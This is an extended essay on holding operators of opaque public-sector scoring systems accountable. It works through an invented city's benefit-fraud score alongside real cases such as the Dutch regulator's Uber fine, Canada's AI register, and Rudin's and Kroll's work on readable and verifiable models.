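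A remedy can come too late even when it doesn't require a lawsuit. The Canadian assessment treats the visa system's effects as moderate and reversible, and applicants can reapply after a refusal. One woman on Reddit wrote that officers had refused visas for her parents, whom she wanted with her when she gave birth in November. She was deciding whether to apply again or wait until the next year, when a visa would come too late for the birth.

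In the Houston, SyRI and South African cases, a union or campaign groups challenged a policy, not just one person's result. Loomis challenged his own sentence and lost, while the Austrian phone customer won a right to information. These are a few prominent cases from different legal systems, so they can't establish that collective challenges usually do better. But organisations can gather evidence from many people and afford a case that lasts for years.

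If the cleaner wins, the tribunal will restore her benefit and cancel the repayment, but the model will stay the same. Next year she will probably report several income changes again, and another caseworker may ask for her bank statements.

### A thousand true explanations

Suppose the city sends all 1,000 flagged claimants an accurate explanation of their scores, including the data it used and the changes that would have brought them below 80. The cleaner learns that she was flagged because of her three income changes. She checks the city's record of them and finds it correct.

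Of the 1,000 people flagged, 700 work irregular hours, as in the earlier example. Suppose that the 200 confirmed frauds are distributed like this:

| Flagged claimants | Number | Fraud confirmed | No fraud found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular hours | 700 | 105 (15%) | 595 (85%) |
| Regular hours | 300 | 95 (32%) | 205 (68%) |

A flag is less than half as likely to be right about somebody with irregular hours as about anyone else. The city is therefore investigating these people on much weaker grounds, and could reasonably set a higher threshold for them. The cleaner can't learn this from her explanation, because it would be just as true if the two percentages were reversed.

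Claimants would find it even harder to connect their scores with their countries of birth. The score flagged foreign-born claimants nearly twice as often as the rest, but the model doesn't use country of birth, so no accurate explanation of an individual score would mention it. A foreign-born claimant and a native-born colleague who works the same shifts would both read explanations that cite their income changes.

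Claimants could try to find the pattern by comparing letters. Foreign-born people make up 32 per cent of those flagged and 20 per cent of all claimants. A random sample of about 60 flagged people would be barely large enough to distinguish the two figures, since the margin of error on the 32 per cent would be just under 12 points. But the people who compare letters will not be a random sample. If a migrants' association collects the letters, most will come from foreign-born claimants even if the score flags everyone at the same rate. The 19,000 people below the threshold get no letters, so the group would also need another source for how many claimants were born abroad.

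Collecting explanations can still help. If dozens of cleaners and warehouse workers have letters about income changes, a union will know what to ask the city next. The GDPR makes it easier to bring such cases together by letting people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf. But each person has a right of access only to her own data, and if she asked for other claimants' data, the city would have to protect their privacy.

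The Dutch parents who suspected discrimination had the same difficulty until the Institute for Human Rights obtained figures on everyone who received childcare benefit. In the invented city, an official with the investigation results and records of country of birth could produce the equivalent totals in an afternoon. Freedom of information law might oblige the city to release those totals if it had already compiled them. The rights to an explanation in the GDPR and the AI Act would not entitle the cleaner to ask for them.

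## How operators can be held responsible when nobody can explain the system

The cleaner has no right to the city's totals, but a council, a regulator or a court may have the power to demand them. Suppose the council summons the head of the benefits office, who admits that neither she nor the firm can explain how the network produces its scores. Researchers disagree about how much the council can still achieve.

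### Whether accountability needs understanding

In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Busuioc (2020) argues that public bodies should not use secret or uninterpretable models for high-stakes decisions, such as those that could take away somebody's liberty or benefits. She starts from Bovens's definition of accountability and divides it into three phases: information, explanation and consequences. Problems in one phase carry over to the next. Officials can't justify a model's results if they can't see how it works, and nobody can correct a failure or compensate the people it harmed without first diagnosing it. Officials also have a duty to give reasons for their decisions, and they can't pass that duty on to a supplier.

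She is not satisfied by a separate program that explains a black-box model, because it only approximates the original. She also doubts that governments need black boxes as often as they buy them, and cites work in which models with two or three inputs predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses 137.

But the council can ask the head of the benefits office many questions that don't depend on the weights, such as why the city bought a model that nobody can explain, why it set the threshold by counting its staff, and why nobody has checked the unflagged claims. If her answers are bad, the council can cancel the contract or discipline her. Busuioc's argument allows for this, since she holds managers responsible for the tools they buy and staff for the decisions they make with them. Kroll and colleagues similarly note that choosing a system nobody can interpret over one that people can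 is itself a design decision.

Busuioc would answer that the cleaner still doesn't know why the city picked her. She supports audits, certification and impact assessments, but says they don't address the main issue, the rationale for each decision. The city can account for buying and keeping the system even if nobody can explain the network, but it can't account in the same way for picking this claimant, because "the network gave her 83" doesn't justify the choice.

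In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people can see inside a system without understanding it, and understand it without being able to govern it. Disclosure may only make people cynical if nobody has the power to act on what it reveals. Ananny and Crawford want investigators to study the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software instead of concentrating on the code.

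Ananny and Crawford argue that seeing inside a system isn't enough to control it. The French benefits score illustrates this, because the agency was still scoring families more than two years after campaigners published the weights from an old version. But the campaigners needed those weights to show how the formula treated single parents, so an operator that used Ananny and Crawford's argument as an excuse to disclose nothing would leave its critics with less evidence.

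### The double-standard objection

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues ask whether critics demand more of software than of people, and they think it would be unfair to reject software for failing to provide a deeper explanation than people can. The law accepts a judge's reasons for a sentence even though they don't describe what happened in her brain, and she may have found them after settling on the sentence.

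This is a good objection to comparing the fraud score with an ideal official. Before the city bought the score, caseworkers chose which claims to investigate, and some of them probably relied on hunches. If the city abandoned the score because nobody could explain it, it would return to those hunches, which nobody can explain either.

There are still reasons to treat the caseworker and the score differently. The tribunal can ask the caseworker whether he considered phoning the sister, and he can admit that he didn't and change his mind. He can also be punished for lying. He also affects fewer claims. If 20 caseworkers each choose 50 claims, one who distrusts cleaners affects only his own 50 choices, while a score biased against cleaners affects all 20,000 claims.

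An evaluator can also rerun software, which isn't possible with a person. The expert can enter the cleaner's claim with one fact changed and compare the results, but he can't ask a caseworker to forget her file and start afresh. It is therefore reasonable to demand more testing of the score and to rely more on questioning the caseworker, though not to demand evidence about the score while accepting the old hunches without any.

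In most public systems, a person and a model make the decision together, and adding a person doesn't necessarily make it fairer. Busuioc describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which lay participants used an algorithm's advice to judge defendants' risk. The advice influenced them unevenly, leading to higher risk predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. The participants weren't judges, so the experiment is better evidence that advice can have this effect than of how often it does in court. Busuioc warns that an official who can't understand a model may provide only a "hollow check" on it.

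### Public registers

The council can't question anyone about a system it doesn't know exists. Some governments now publish registers of their systems, and Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 government organisations.

The register has fields for each system's purpose, main users, developer, data sources and results. The government built about 43 per cent of the systems itself and got 38 per cent from outside vendors, including 46 systems from Microsoft. About a fifth of the systems are listed as using personal information, but about a quarter of the entries don't specify what data the system uses.

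The entries contain much less about the staff who use the systems. They rarely describe how employees learn to interpret the output or recognise a failure, and many don't mention that the system could be wrong. For example, Canada's border agency flags high-risk travellers and goods with a tool called Fuzzy Search, which draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The entry barely mentions how officers review the flags, so a reader can't tell whether a match automatically triggers screening or is only a hint to the officer.

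According to Das and colleagues, 86 per cent of the systems are for government employees, but such systems can still affect the public. Officers use Fuzzy Search, for example, but travellers bear the consequences of its mistakes. The invented city's fraud score would also count as a tool for employees, since only caseworkers see it. Anyone looking for systems that affect the public would have to ignore the column for intended users and read the descriptions.

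Some systems may be missing from the register. Canada's immigration department uses a tool called Chinook to process visa and permit applications, and critics have raised concerns about it for years. The register has no entry under that name. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the department may have listed it under a different one, but an applicant who searches for Chinook will find nothing. Most of the Canadian government's more than 200 departments and agencies don't appear in the register, and a reader can't tell whether they have no AI systems or haven't reported them.

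Das and colleagues studied only the register's contents and interpreted its descriptions by hand. Their findings therefore show that the public can't learn about border officers' training from the register, not that the officers lack training. The researchers worry that publishing such entries will look like accountability without providing any. This seems too pessimistic if somebody uses the register as a starting point, as they recommend, because even a thin entry gives a journalist the name of a system and a department to question.

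Australia's Information Commissioner reviewed 23 agencies and found that only four (17 per cent) disclosed their use of automated decision-making.

The hypothetical city could write a short, useful entry reporting that the system flagged 1,000 claims last year, that 200 of them were confirmed as fraud, and that nobody checked any unflagged claims. A councillor without technical training could then ask why the unflagged claims weren't checked.

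### What the Dutch regulator had to prove against Uber

A regulator can punish an operator without finding out how its model works. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for how it blocked drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The fine would be the second-largest yet under the GDPR, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

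Uber's systems tracked drivers' behavior and customer ratings. If the software flagged possible fraud, such as an unnecessary detour to inflate a fare, it suspended the driver's account. According to the Dutch authority, low ratings also led to suspension, and persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. In 2020, a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

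The Dutch authority relied mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR, which prohibits significant decisions that a machine makes alone, so it had to establish two facts. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions. The authority also found that the decisions affected drivers significantly, because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money from rides. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board of European data protection regulators, reports that Uber committed a second breach by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions.

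None of this required the authority to work out why the software suspected a particular driver, or whether it was right, so the finding against Uber doesn't establish whether its fraud detection was any good. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) points out that the GDPR doesn't prohibit companies from scoring drivers or deactivating their accounts. A company that removes every driver whose average rating falls below 4.5 stars may break the law by letting software apply that rule alone, even though everybody can understand it. Another company might lawfully use a network that nobody can explain, provided that a person properly reviews each case.

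Outsiders can sometimes gather evidence that no human took part in a decision. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association, helped Uber drivers retrieve their data. In its press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), the association says its research revealed that deactivation was automated. Its founder told Reuters that the association was preparing a class action seeking compensation for drivers, so it has an interest in the case.

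Uber disputes part of the finding. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies include human review. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one of the five years and leaves out drivers suspended for suspected fraud, so it doesn't show how many people the system affected. The authority has not published a total.

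The fine was about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum was 4 per cent. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. Uber is also contesting the authority's fines from 2023 and 2024. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR. The announced fine is therefore a poor guide to what the operator will pay. The decision also came six years after the complaint. Uber has stopped the violations, according to the EDPB, but a fine doesn't compensate drivers for the income they lost.

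Other operators might respond to the case by hiring somebody to approve every suspension without looking at it. The Dutch authority anticipated this in draft guidance in 2025, and argued that a reviewer must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when appropriate. A reviewer who sees only the words "fraud suspected" can't tell when that is. But a reviewer doesn't have to understand the model if she can examine the trip herself. With a map, the traffic reports and the driver's explanation, she can judge whether the detour was necessary.

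Later cases may be harder to prove. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a Dutch court document, the claimants allege that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. Losing an account affects a driver's income, but one fare or one missed ride usually makes little difference, so the claimants may need to show how these decisions add up. The law could also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under that text, an operator could fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

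### Who has to prove that the system works

Under Article 22, the Dutch authority had a fairly simple question to answer. A forum judging whether a system works well may have to decide without enough evidence, and the result then depends on who has the burden of proof.

After 500 random checks, the invented city knew that its score caught between 31 and 76 per cent of the fraud. If a rule required a fraud score to catch at least half, these checks could not show whether the city's score complied, since the true figure could be above or below that. The side that had to prove its case would therefore lose, whether that was a claimants' association trying to show that the score failed or the city trying to show that it passed.

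Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much evidence exists. Before the random checks, recall could have been anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent, so whoever had to prove anything about it would almost certainly have failed. Only the city can order such checks, because a claimants' association has no power to open 500 people's files. The city has a reason to pay for them if it bears the burden, but if claimants bear it, the city is safest never checking an unflagged claim.

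Such a burden need not amount to a ban. The city could already prove that its score catches at least a quarter of the fraud and, even more easily, that it finds more fraud than choosing claims at random. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 randomly chosen claims would contain about 20 frauds, or about 32 at the top of the range, whereas the score found 200. Much therefore depends on which standard the city has to meet. If it could choose its own, it would probably choose the comparison with random selection, which the score passes easily even though its flags are much less reliable for people with irregular hours.

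The burden of proof can also shift to the operator partway through a case, once figures support the accusation. This happened to the tax authority in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal. The rule spares operators from answering unsupported accusations, but it helps claimants only if somebody can get the figures. In the Dutch case, that took an official investigation.

The same question arises in the cleaner's own appeal. Suppose that 90 per cent of flagged claimants who committed fraud have an unexplained payment in their bank statements, and so do 30 per cent of flagged claimants who are honest. If the city's 200 findings of fraud are correct, the numbers are:

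| Flagged claimants | Number | With an unexplained payment |
|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud | 200 | 180 |
| Honest | 800 | 240 |
| All | 1,000 | 420 |

Of the 420 people with both a high score and an unexplained payment, 240 (57 per cent) are honest. The city therefore needs more evidence against the cleaner if it has to prove that fraud is more likely than not. But if she has to prove that the payments were loans, she may lose simply because she and her sister never wrote anything down. The tribunal can reach either result without knowing how the network produced her score of 83.

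European law already puts part of the burden on operators. Article 5 of the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it follows the regulation's principles, including fairness and the accuracy of personal data. The article doesn't specify how much fraud a scoring system must detect, so somebody would still have to set that standard.

Under a strict burden of proof, a town with only 300 claims might never find enough frauds to prove anything about its score, even if the score worked well. The town could escape the burden by dropping the software and letting caseworkers choose which claims to investigate by instinct, unless the same rule applied to them. The double-standard objection is useful here, because claimants gain nothing if the town replaces a score backed by weak evidence with a practice backed by none.

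### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Suppose the city publishes its error rates, but the cleaner still suspects that it used a different rule for her. She might wonder whether an official with a grudge chose her file and made up the score later. Kroll and colleagues propose a way for the city to prove otherwise without publishing the system's weights. They want systems to have "procedural regularity", meaning that the operator announces a set of rules and applies them consistently in every case.

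The method uses a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope that the city leaves in public view. The city could use it as follows:

1. Before scoring anyone, the city puts the 4,201 weights and the threshold of 80 into a single file, *W*. This file is the rule.
2. It picks a long random number, *r*, and keeps it secret. It runs *W* and *r* through a hash function, *H*, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters:

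$$c = H(W, r)$$

3. It publishes the string *c*, the commitment, in the local newspaper.
4. When it scores the cleaner, it makes a similar commitment to her 40 fields and her score, and gives her a copy. Nobody can then quietly alter her record.
5. If she challenges the score, the city proves that the rule inside *c*, applied to her 40 fields, gives 83.

This works because a good hash function makes it practically impossible to find a different rule that produces the same *c*. The city therefore can't change the weights in June and claim it had used the new ones since January. Outsiders also can't work backwards from *c* to the weights, partly because of the random number. If the city committed to the threshold alone, without a random number, anyone could hash every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which matched.

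Finally, the city could open the envelope for a judge by giving her *W* and *r*. She would run them through the hash function and compare the result with the string in the newspaper. If they matched, she would enter the cleaner's fields and check that the score came to 83. This would also solve the expert's earlier problem of finding out whether the city was running this version on the day it scored the cleaner.

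The city can also convince the cleaner herself that it did the calculation honestly, without opening the envelope, by using a zero-knowledge proof. In a simple kind, the city scrambles and seals the calculation, and the cleaner's computer randomly demands one of two checks. An honest city can pass either check, but a cheating city can prepare for only one, so it has a 50% chance of being caught in each round. Neither check reveals the weights, because the city scrambles the calculation afresh for each round. After 40 rounds, a cheating city would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance (2⁻⁴⁰) of escaping detection.

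Commitments can also show that a random choice was fair. The city could commit to a secret number on Monday, combine it with the national lottery draw on Tuesday, and use the result to select 500 unflagged claims for checking. The city can't steer the selection because it doesn't control the lottery, and claimants can't predict it because they don't know the secret number. Kroll and colleagues apply their approach to the diversity visa lottery, in which the US State Department selects potential immigrants at random.

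All of this works equally well for a points table and a neural network, since nobody has to understand the rule to check that the city followed it. But the city has to plan ahead, because a commitment made now can't prove which rule it used to score the cleaner last year. Kroll and colleagues stress that designers can achieve far more by building in such tools from the start than by adding them to a finished system.

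The proof has limits even when the cryptography is perfect. Everyone must be able to see the same commitment, *c*, because otherwise the city could apply a different rule to each claimant. The proof doesn't show that the data was true, so it could be valid even if the city had scored the cleaner on her namesake's debts. It also doesn't cover the caseworker who didn't believe her or an investigation that an official opened without using the score.

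The proof also does not show that the rule is a good one, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. A city could commit to adding 30 points for everyone born abroad and then prove, 20,000 times, that it had done exactly that. Kroll and colleagues suggest extending the method to prove some facts about the rule itself, such as that it does not use race. But the invented city could validly prove that its model does not use country of birth, and the score would still flag foreign-born claimants nearly twice as often as everyone else.

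## Which limits can be designed away, and when a system should not be used

The tribunal's expert could not find out some things about the fraud score, often because of a decision somebody had made years earlier. The firm built a network instead of a points table, nobody noted that half the training files came from one anti-fraud drive, and the city made no plans to check unflagged claims. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that opacity always comes from such decisions.

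### The charge of malpractice

Joshua Kroll, also the lead author of *Accountable Algorithms*, points out that people build software for a purpose, and that before they use it, somebody decides, formally or informally, that it is fit for that purpose. That person must have had reasons, and outsiders can examine them even if nobody can follow the calculations. Kroll therefore thinks it is a "category error" to call a system inscrutable, because this blames a machine for what its designers and operators chose. He calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice, and wants a theory of software malpractice like those for medicine and engineering.

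Outsiders can question a system's design or measure its results without reading its weights. Kroll describes a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers. A reviewer can reject it without tracing its calculations, because dressing well does not make someone creditworthy. In safety-critical fields, engineers present software with an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the software works as intended.

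Kroll accepts that mathematical limits can make software difficult or impossible to examine, but says designers can avoid those limits by building systems to be examined. This is good advice, but people may still believe a system is fit for purpose on very little evidence. When the city bought the score, nobody had evidence that it finds most of the fraud. Asking Kroll's questions would reveal that gap, but someone would still have to gather the evidence.

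Kroll says a bad outcome is malpractice only if more responsible behaviour could have prevented it, and he admits that what counts as responsible enough is almost entirely unexplored. To judge the city, the council needs to know which gaps in the city's knowledge were avoidable.

### Design, money or neither

| What the expert could not establish | What would have helped |
|---|---|
| Why the network gave the cleaner 83 | Design: a model simple enough to read |
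| Whether the program ever flags a spotless claimant | Design: software written so that somebody can prove what it does |
| Which version of the model scored her | Design: saved versions |
| Why one neighbourhood scores so high | Design: notes on where the training files came from |
| How much fraud the score misses | Money: investigations of random unflagged claims |
| Whether it misses more fraud in one group than in another | Money: more of the same investigations |
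| How a jailed defendant would have behaved if released | Neither |
| Whether the score will still work next year | Neither |
| Which of two error rates matters more | Neither: somebody has to decide |

The charge of malpractice fits the first four rows well. Each remedy existed when the firm built the score and would have cost little, but most work only if applied early. If nobody recorded where the training files came from, better design today will help only the next model.

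How excusable it is to leave a system untested depends on what testing would cost. A city that spends heavily on software and nothing on finding out whether it works has behaved irresponsibly. A village that can't afford a hundred extra investigations to check its software has a better excuse, though it could also have decided not to buy the software.

For the last three rows, no change to the design would have produced the missing evidence, so its absence isn't malpractice. Kroll could rightly answer that a court still chose to use a bail score it couldn't fully test, but then the court's fault would lie in using the score.

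### Simple systems that people keep secret

Many systems that critics call black boxes would be easy to understand if their owners released them. Foryciarz, Leufer and Szymielewicz (2020), writing for the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon, point out that many well-known systems accused of bias relied on simple techniques such as logistic regression or decision trees. They blame commentators for calling both simple and complex systems black boxes, which gives the owners of simple ones an excuse for secrecy.

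The Dutch fraud scorecard and the French benefits score, both simple formulas, fit this description. COMPAS may too. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that its documentation suggests people could interpret it if it weren't proprietary.

Owners sometimes withhold even the documents about a system. The European Commission funded iBorderCtrl, a project to build a lie detector for the EU's borders. When a member of the European Parliament asked for its ethics assessment, the authorities refused because the report was "commercial information". Foryciarz and colleagues say that neither the Commission nor the developers gave any evidence that a technical barrier kept outsiders from inspecting the software. A council that hears "nobody can explain it" should therefore first ask what kind of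 model it is. If it is a points table, the problem is secrecy, and the council can solve it by ordering disclosure.

### A model that people can read

If the model really is too complex to read, the firm could replace it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that designers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of building black boxes and then attaching explanations to them. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would be the same model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases.

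Her main example is a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that its error rates on the Broward County data were similar to those of COMPAS. A defendant can work out his own prediction in seconds. He can also see exactly what to object to. The list counts a 19-year-old man with a clean record as a risk purely because of his age and sex, which may well be unjust.

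Models with fewer inputs are also less prone to clerical mistakes. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error. The figure would be 73 per cent for 130 entries, 33 per cent for the city's 40 fields, and 5 per cent for a points table with five fields.

To learn such a list, CORELS searches for the rules *f* that minimise

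$$\frac{\text{wrongly classified files}}{\text{all files}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

The designer sets λ, the penalty for each added rule. With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point, which means at least 40 fewer errors in the city's 4,000 files. Searching all possible lists would take an extremely long time, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

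### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful data like the city's. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent. Her team gained far more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and starting again. She says she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

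*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) offers a reason. Some outcomes are noisy, meaning that they are hard to predict however good the model. In the city, for example, a finding of fraud can depend on whether a caseworker believes a claimant about her sister, which no pattern in the 40 fields will reveal. When outcomes are this noisy, many different models do about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, and the larger it is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a loan dataset for which researchers found models that were both readable and accurate, although the organisers of the competition it came from had thought this impossible. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) warns, however, that the argument may be weaker when outcomes contain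 little noise.

In comparisons on real data, the performance lost by using a readable model instead of a black box varies. *XNNTab* (2025) tested models on seven datasets using F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and reaches 1 for a perfect model. On five of them, the better of two readable models (a logistic regression and a decision tree) came within 0.05 of the best black box. On the other two, it fell short by 0.10 and 0.19. The choice of readable model also mattered. On one dataset, the logistic regression scored 0.36 and the decision tree 0.93, against 0.97 for the best black box.

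A firm can't know in advance which readable model to choose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For sorting cases into two classes, such as fraud and no fraud, it found no stable ranking among most of the methods, and a dataset's properties did not help predict which would perform best. Methods that search for very short models also took significantly longer to train. The paper compared readable models only with one another, so it doesn't measure what a city gives up by avoiding black boxes.

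*Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) compares simple and complex models for a public decision in Denmark, using predictions of which university applicants would complete their degrees. Out of 1,000 pairs made up of one student who graduated and one who didn't, the most complex model, a transformer, ranked 696 pairs correctly. A logistic regression ranked 685 correctly, and average school grades combined with the choice of programme ranked up to 646 correctly. The logistic regression therefore provided most of the transformer's improvement over grades and programme choice.

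People may not understand a decision even when the model behind it is readable. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes research on policy problems. That research found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but it also found that readable models were not inherently easier to explain.

The firm should build both a points table and a network, and compare them. Suppose a points table with five fields would find 190 frauds in 1,000 investigations a year, and the network would find 200. The council can then decide whether finding ten more frauds a year is worth using a score that nobody can explain to a tribunal.

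### Random checks and the people who undergo them

To measure missed fraud, the city has to investigate random unflagged claims, and it can build this into the system from the start. If it reserves 100 of its 1,000 investigations each year for these claims, it gives up investigating the 100 flagged claims with the lowest scores, and the random checks will find about one fraud. The same checks would show whether the fraud rate among unflagged claimants is rising, and would give the next model some training files not selected on suspicion. But the city would need five years to collect 500 checks, and by then both the claimants and the model may have changed.

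Random checks also burden honest claimants. If 500 checks find five frauds, 495 honest people have to hand over their bank statements although nobody suspects them of anything. To measure fairly how much fraud the score misses, the city has to search equally hard among flagged and unflagged claimants. If it checked unflagged claimants more gently, for instance by asking for statements only when their incomes disagreed with tax records, the score would appear to miss less fraud than it does. The city should tell people that it chose them at random, and keep the checks as short as it can.

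### Logs and old versions

A useful log of the cleaner's case would record the numbers behind her score, why the caseworker opened her file, what evidence he relied on, and what the tribunal later decided. The numbers for all 20,000 claims would take up about 6 megabytes, roughly the size of a phone photo. The caseworkers' time is the larger burden, but if each entry takes three minutes, a year's 1,000 investigations need only 50 hours.

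Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording vast amounts of information about decisions raises concerns about privacy and surveillance. Somebody could steal a log of the cleaner's finances, and managers could use a log of every caseworker's hesitation to monitor staff. Incomplete records can also mislead. If the city logs only the model's outputs, a jump in mistaken findings will look like the model's fault, even if it happened because a new manager told the caseworkers not to believe anyone.

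Old versions of the network take up even less storage, since 4,201 weights fit into about 17 kilobytes. The firm must also save the surrounding software. Kroll argues that designers can make any system reproducible, including one that uses random numbers. He blames poor engineering when they don't, and calls it malpractice if the system ought to have been reproducible.

That standard is harder to meet when part of the system belongs to someone else, such as the rented language model that rates how evasive claimants sound. The city can save each rating to prove what the model returned. But once the provider retires the model, nobody can test whether changing a sentence in the caseworker's notes changes the rating. The firm could keep that ability by running a model with openly available weights on its own computers or by paying the provider to preserve the version in use. It could also leave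 the rating out, which is the cheapest option unless the rating greatly improves the score.

### Terms to settle before signing

The city has the most power over the firm before it signs the contract. Cobbe and colleagues recommend that operators set test or acceptance criteria for anything they buy, and that they be able to audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. The contract for the fraud score could give an auditor the right to see the weights and training files, require the firm to announce every new version, and let the city publish error rates. It should also require the firm to obtain similar rights from the data broker, because the city has no contract with the broker.

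The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states concerned with human rights, advises public authorities not to buy AI systems from suppliers who refuse to waive secrecy that obstructs a human rights assessment or its publication (quoted in Foryciarz and colleagues).

Contract terms that give auditors a right of access can raise the price or drive bidders away. A small city may have no influence over a large supplier, though it could buy jointly with others. Even with a right of access, an auditor can get only information that exists.

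### A procedure for judging a system beforehand

A council can find out before buying whether anyone will be able to evaluate a system. It needs a simplified form of the assurance case, written by people who are trying to find its weak points:

1. Write down each claim that the firm or the city makes for the system, precisely enough that evidence could prove it false. "Helps to fight fraud" is too vague, but "catches at least 40 per cent of fraud" will do.
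2. Name the evidence that would refute the claim.
3. Say who holds that evidence and whether they have to hand it over. If nobody holds it, say who could collect it.
4. Estimate the cost in money, staff time and trouble for the people involved.

The council then chooses one of three verdicts. A system is **evaluable** if someone independent can test every important claim at an acceptable cost. It is **evaluable after redesign** if changes to the model, the records or the contract would make that possible. It is **not evaluable** if an important claim would remain untestable whatever the firm and the city changed.

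The firm can cheat by claiming very little, so other people must be able to add claims. A claimants' association might add the claim that the score is equally reliable for people with irregular hours, which the firm would be unlikely to volunteer. The firm may also withdraw a claim that nobody can test, but then the council has to decide whether the system is worth buying without that claim.

### The verdict on the fraud score

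For the newer version of the score, with the broker's rating and the rented language model, the council's list might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence that would refute it | Who holds it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finds more fraud than random selection | As much fraud in random claims as in flagged ones | The city | None beyond the 500 checks already made |
| It catches at least 40 per cent of fraud | Too many frauds among unflagged claims | Nobody yet | About 2,000 random checks |
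| It is equally reliable for people with irregular hours | A lower rate of confirmed fraud among those it flags | The city | An afternoon |
| The findings of fraud are correct | A second caseworker, who hasn't seen the score, disagrees | The city and the claimants | 200 files to re-examine |
| Anyone with access can reproduce a score | A rerun that gives a different number | The firm, the broker and the model provider | New contracts and saved versions |

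The second claim needs the most work. Suppose the city makes 2,000 random checks and finds 20 frauds. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.61 to 1.54 per cent, which means between 116 and 293 missed frauds among the 19,000 unflagged claims. Recall is then somewhere from

$$\frac{200}{200+293} \approx 41\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{200}{200+116} \approx 63\%$$

The first 500 checks left a range of 31 to 76 per cent, and four times as many would roughly halve its width. They would also use up two years of the caseworkers' time and put 1,980 honest people through an investigation.

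The number of checks needed depends heavily on the exact claim. If the firm promised only to catch a third of the fraud, about 700 checks would be enough, provided that frauds turned up at the same rate. If it promised half, and the true figure were 51 per cent, the city would have to check roughly 16,700 of the 19,000 claims to be sure. The firm should therefore promise a third or 40 per cent, because a promise of half sounds only slightly more ambitious but would take too many checks to test.

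The score can be evaluated after a redesign. The city has to pay for random checks and keep logs, and the firm has to save old versions, get audit rights from the broker and probably drop the language model's rating. Being able to evaluate the score doesn't make it good, and it has already failed the third claim, because 15 per cent of its flags on people with irregular hours are right, compared with 32 per cent for everyone else.

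If a housing office ranks applicants with a published points table and claims only to apply the council's rules, a clerk can check any applicant's total, so the system can already be evaluated. A court, by contrast, might detain everyone who scores above a certain level, claiming that most of them would otherwise commit a violent crime. That claim cannot be evaluated if the court will not release any of them to find out.

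### Why organisations abandon algorithms

Organisations rarely withdraw a system because they have worked through a list like this. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, including chatbots, facial recognition and systems for allocating benefits. By the time they wrote, 24 of the 40 algorithms had been abandoned in at least one place.

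In most of the 24 cases, the organisation that built or used the system decided to stop. Few of these organisations publicly explained why, and those that did often mentioned harm. Johnson and colleagues suspect other motives, such as pressure from shareholders, but they used only public documents and did not interview the decision-makers.

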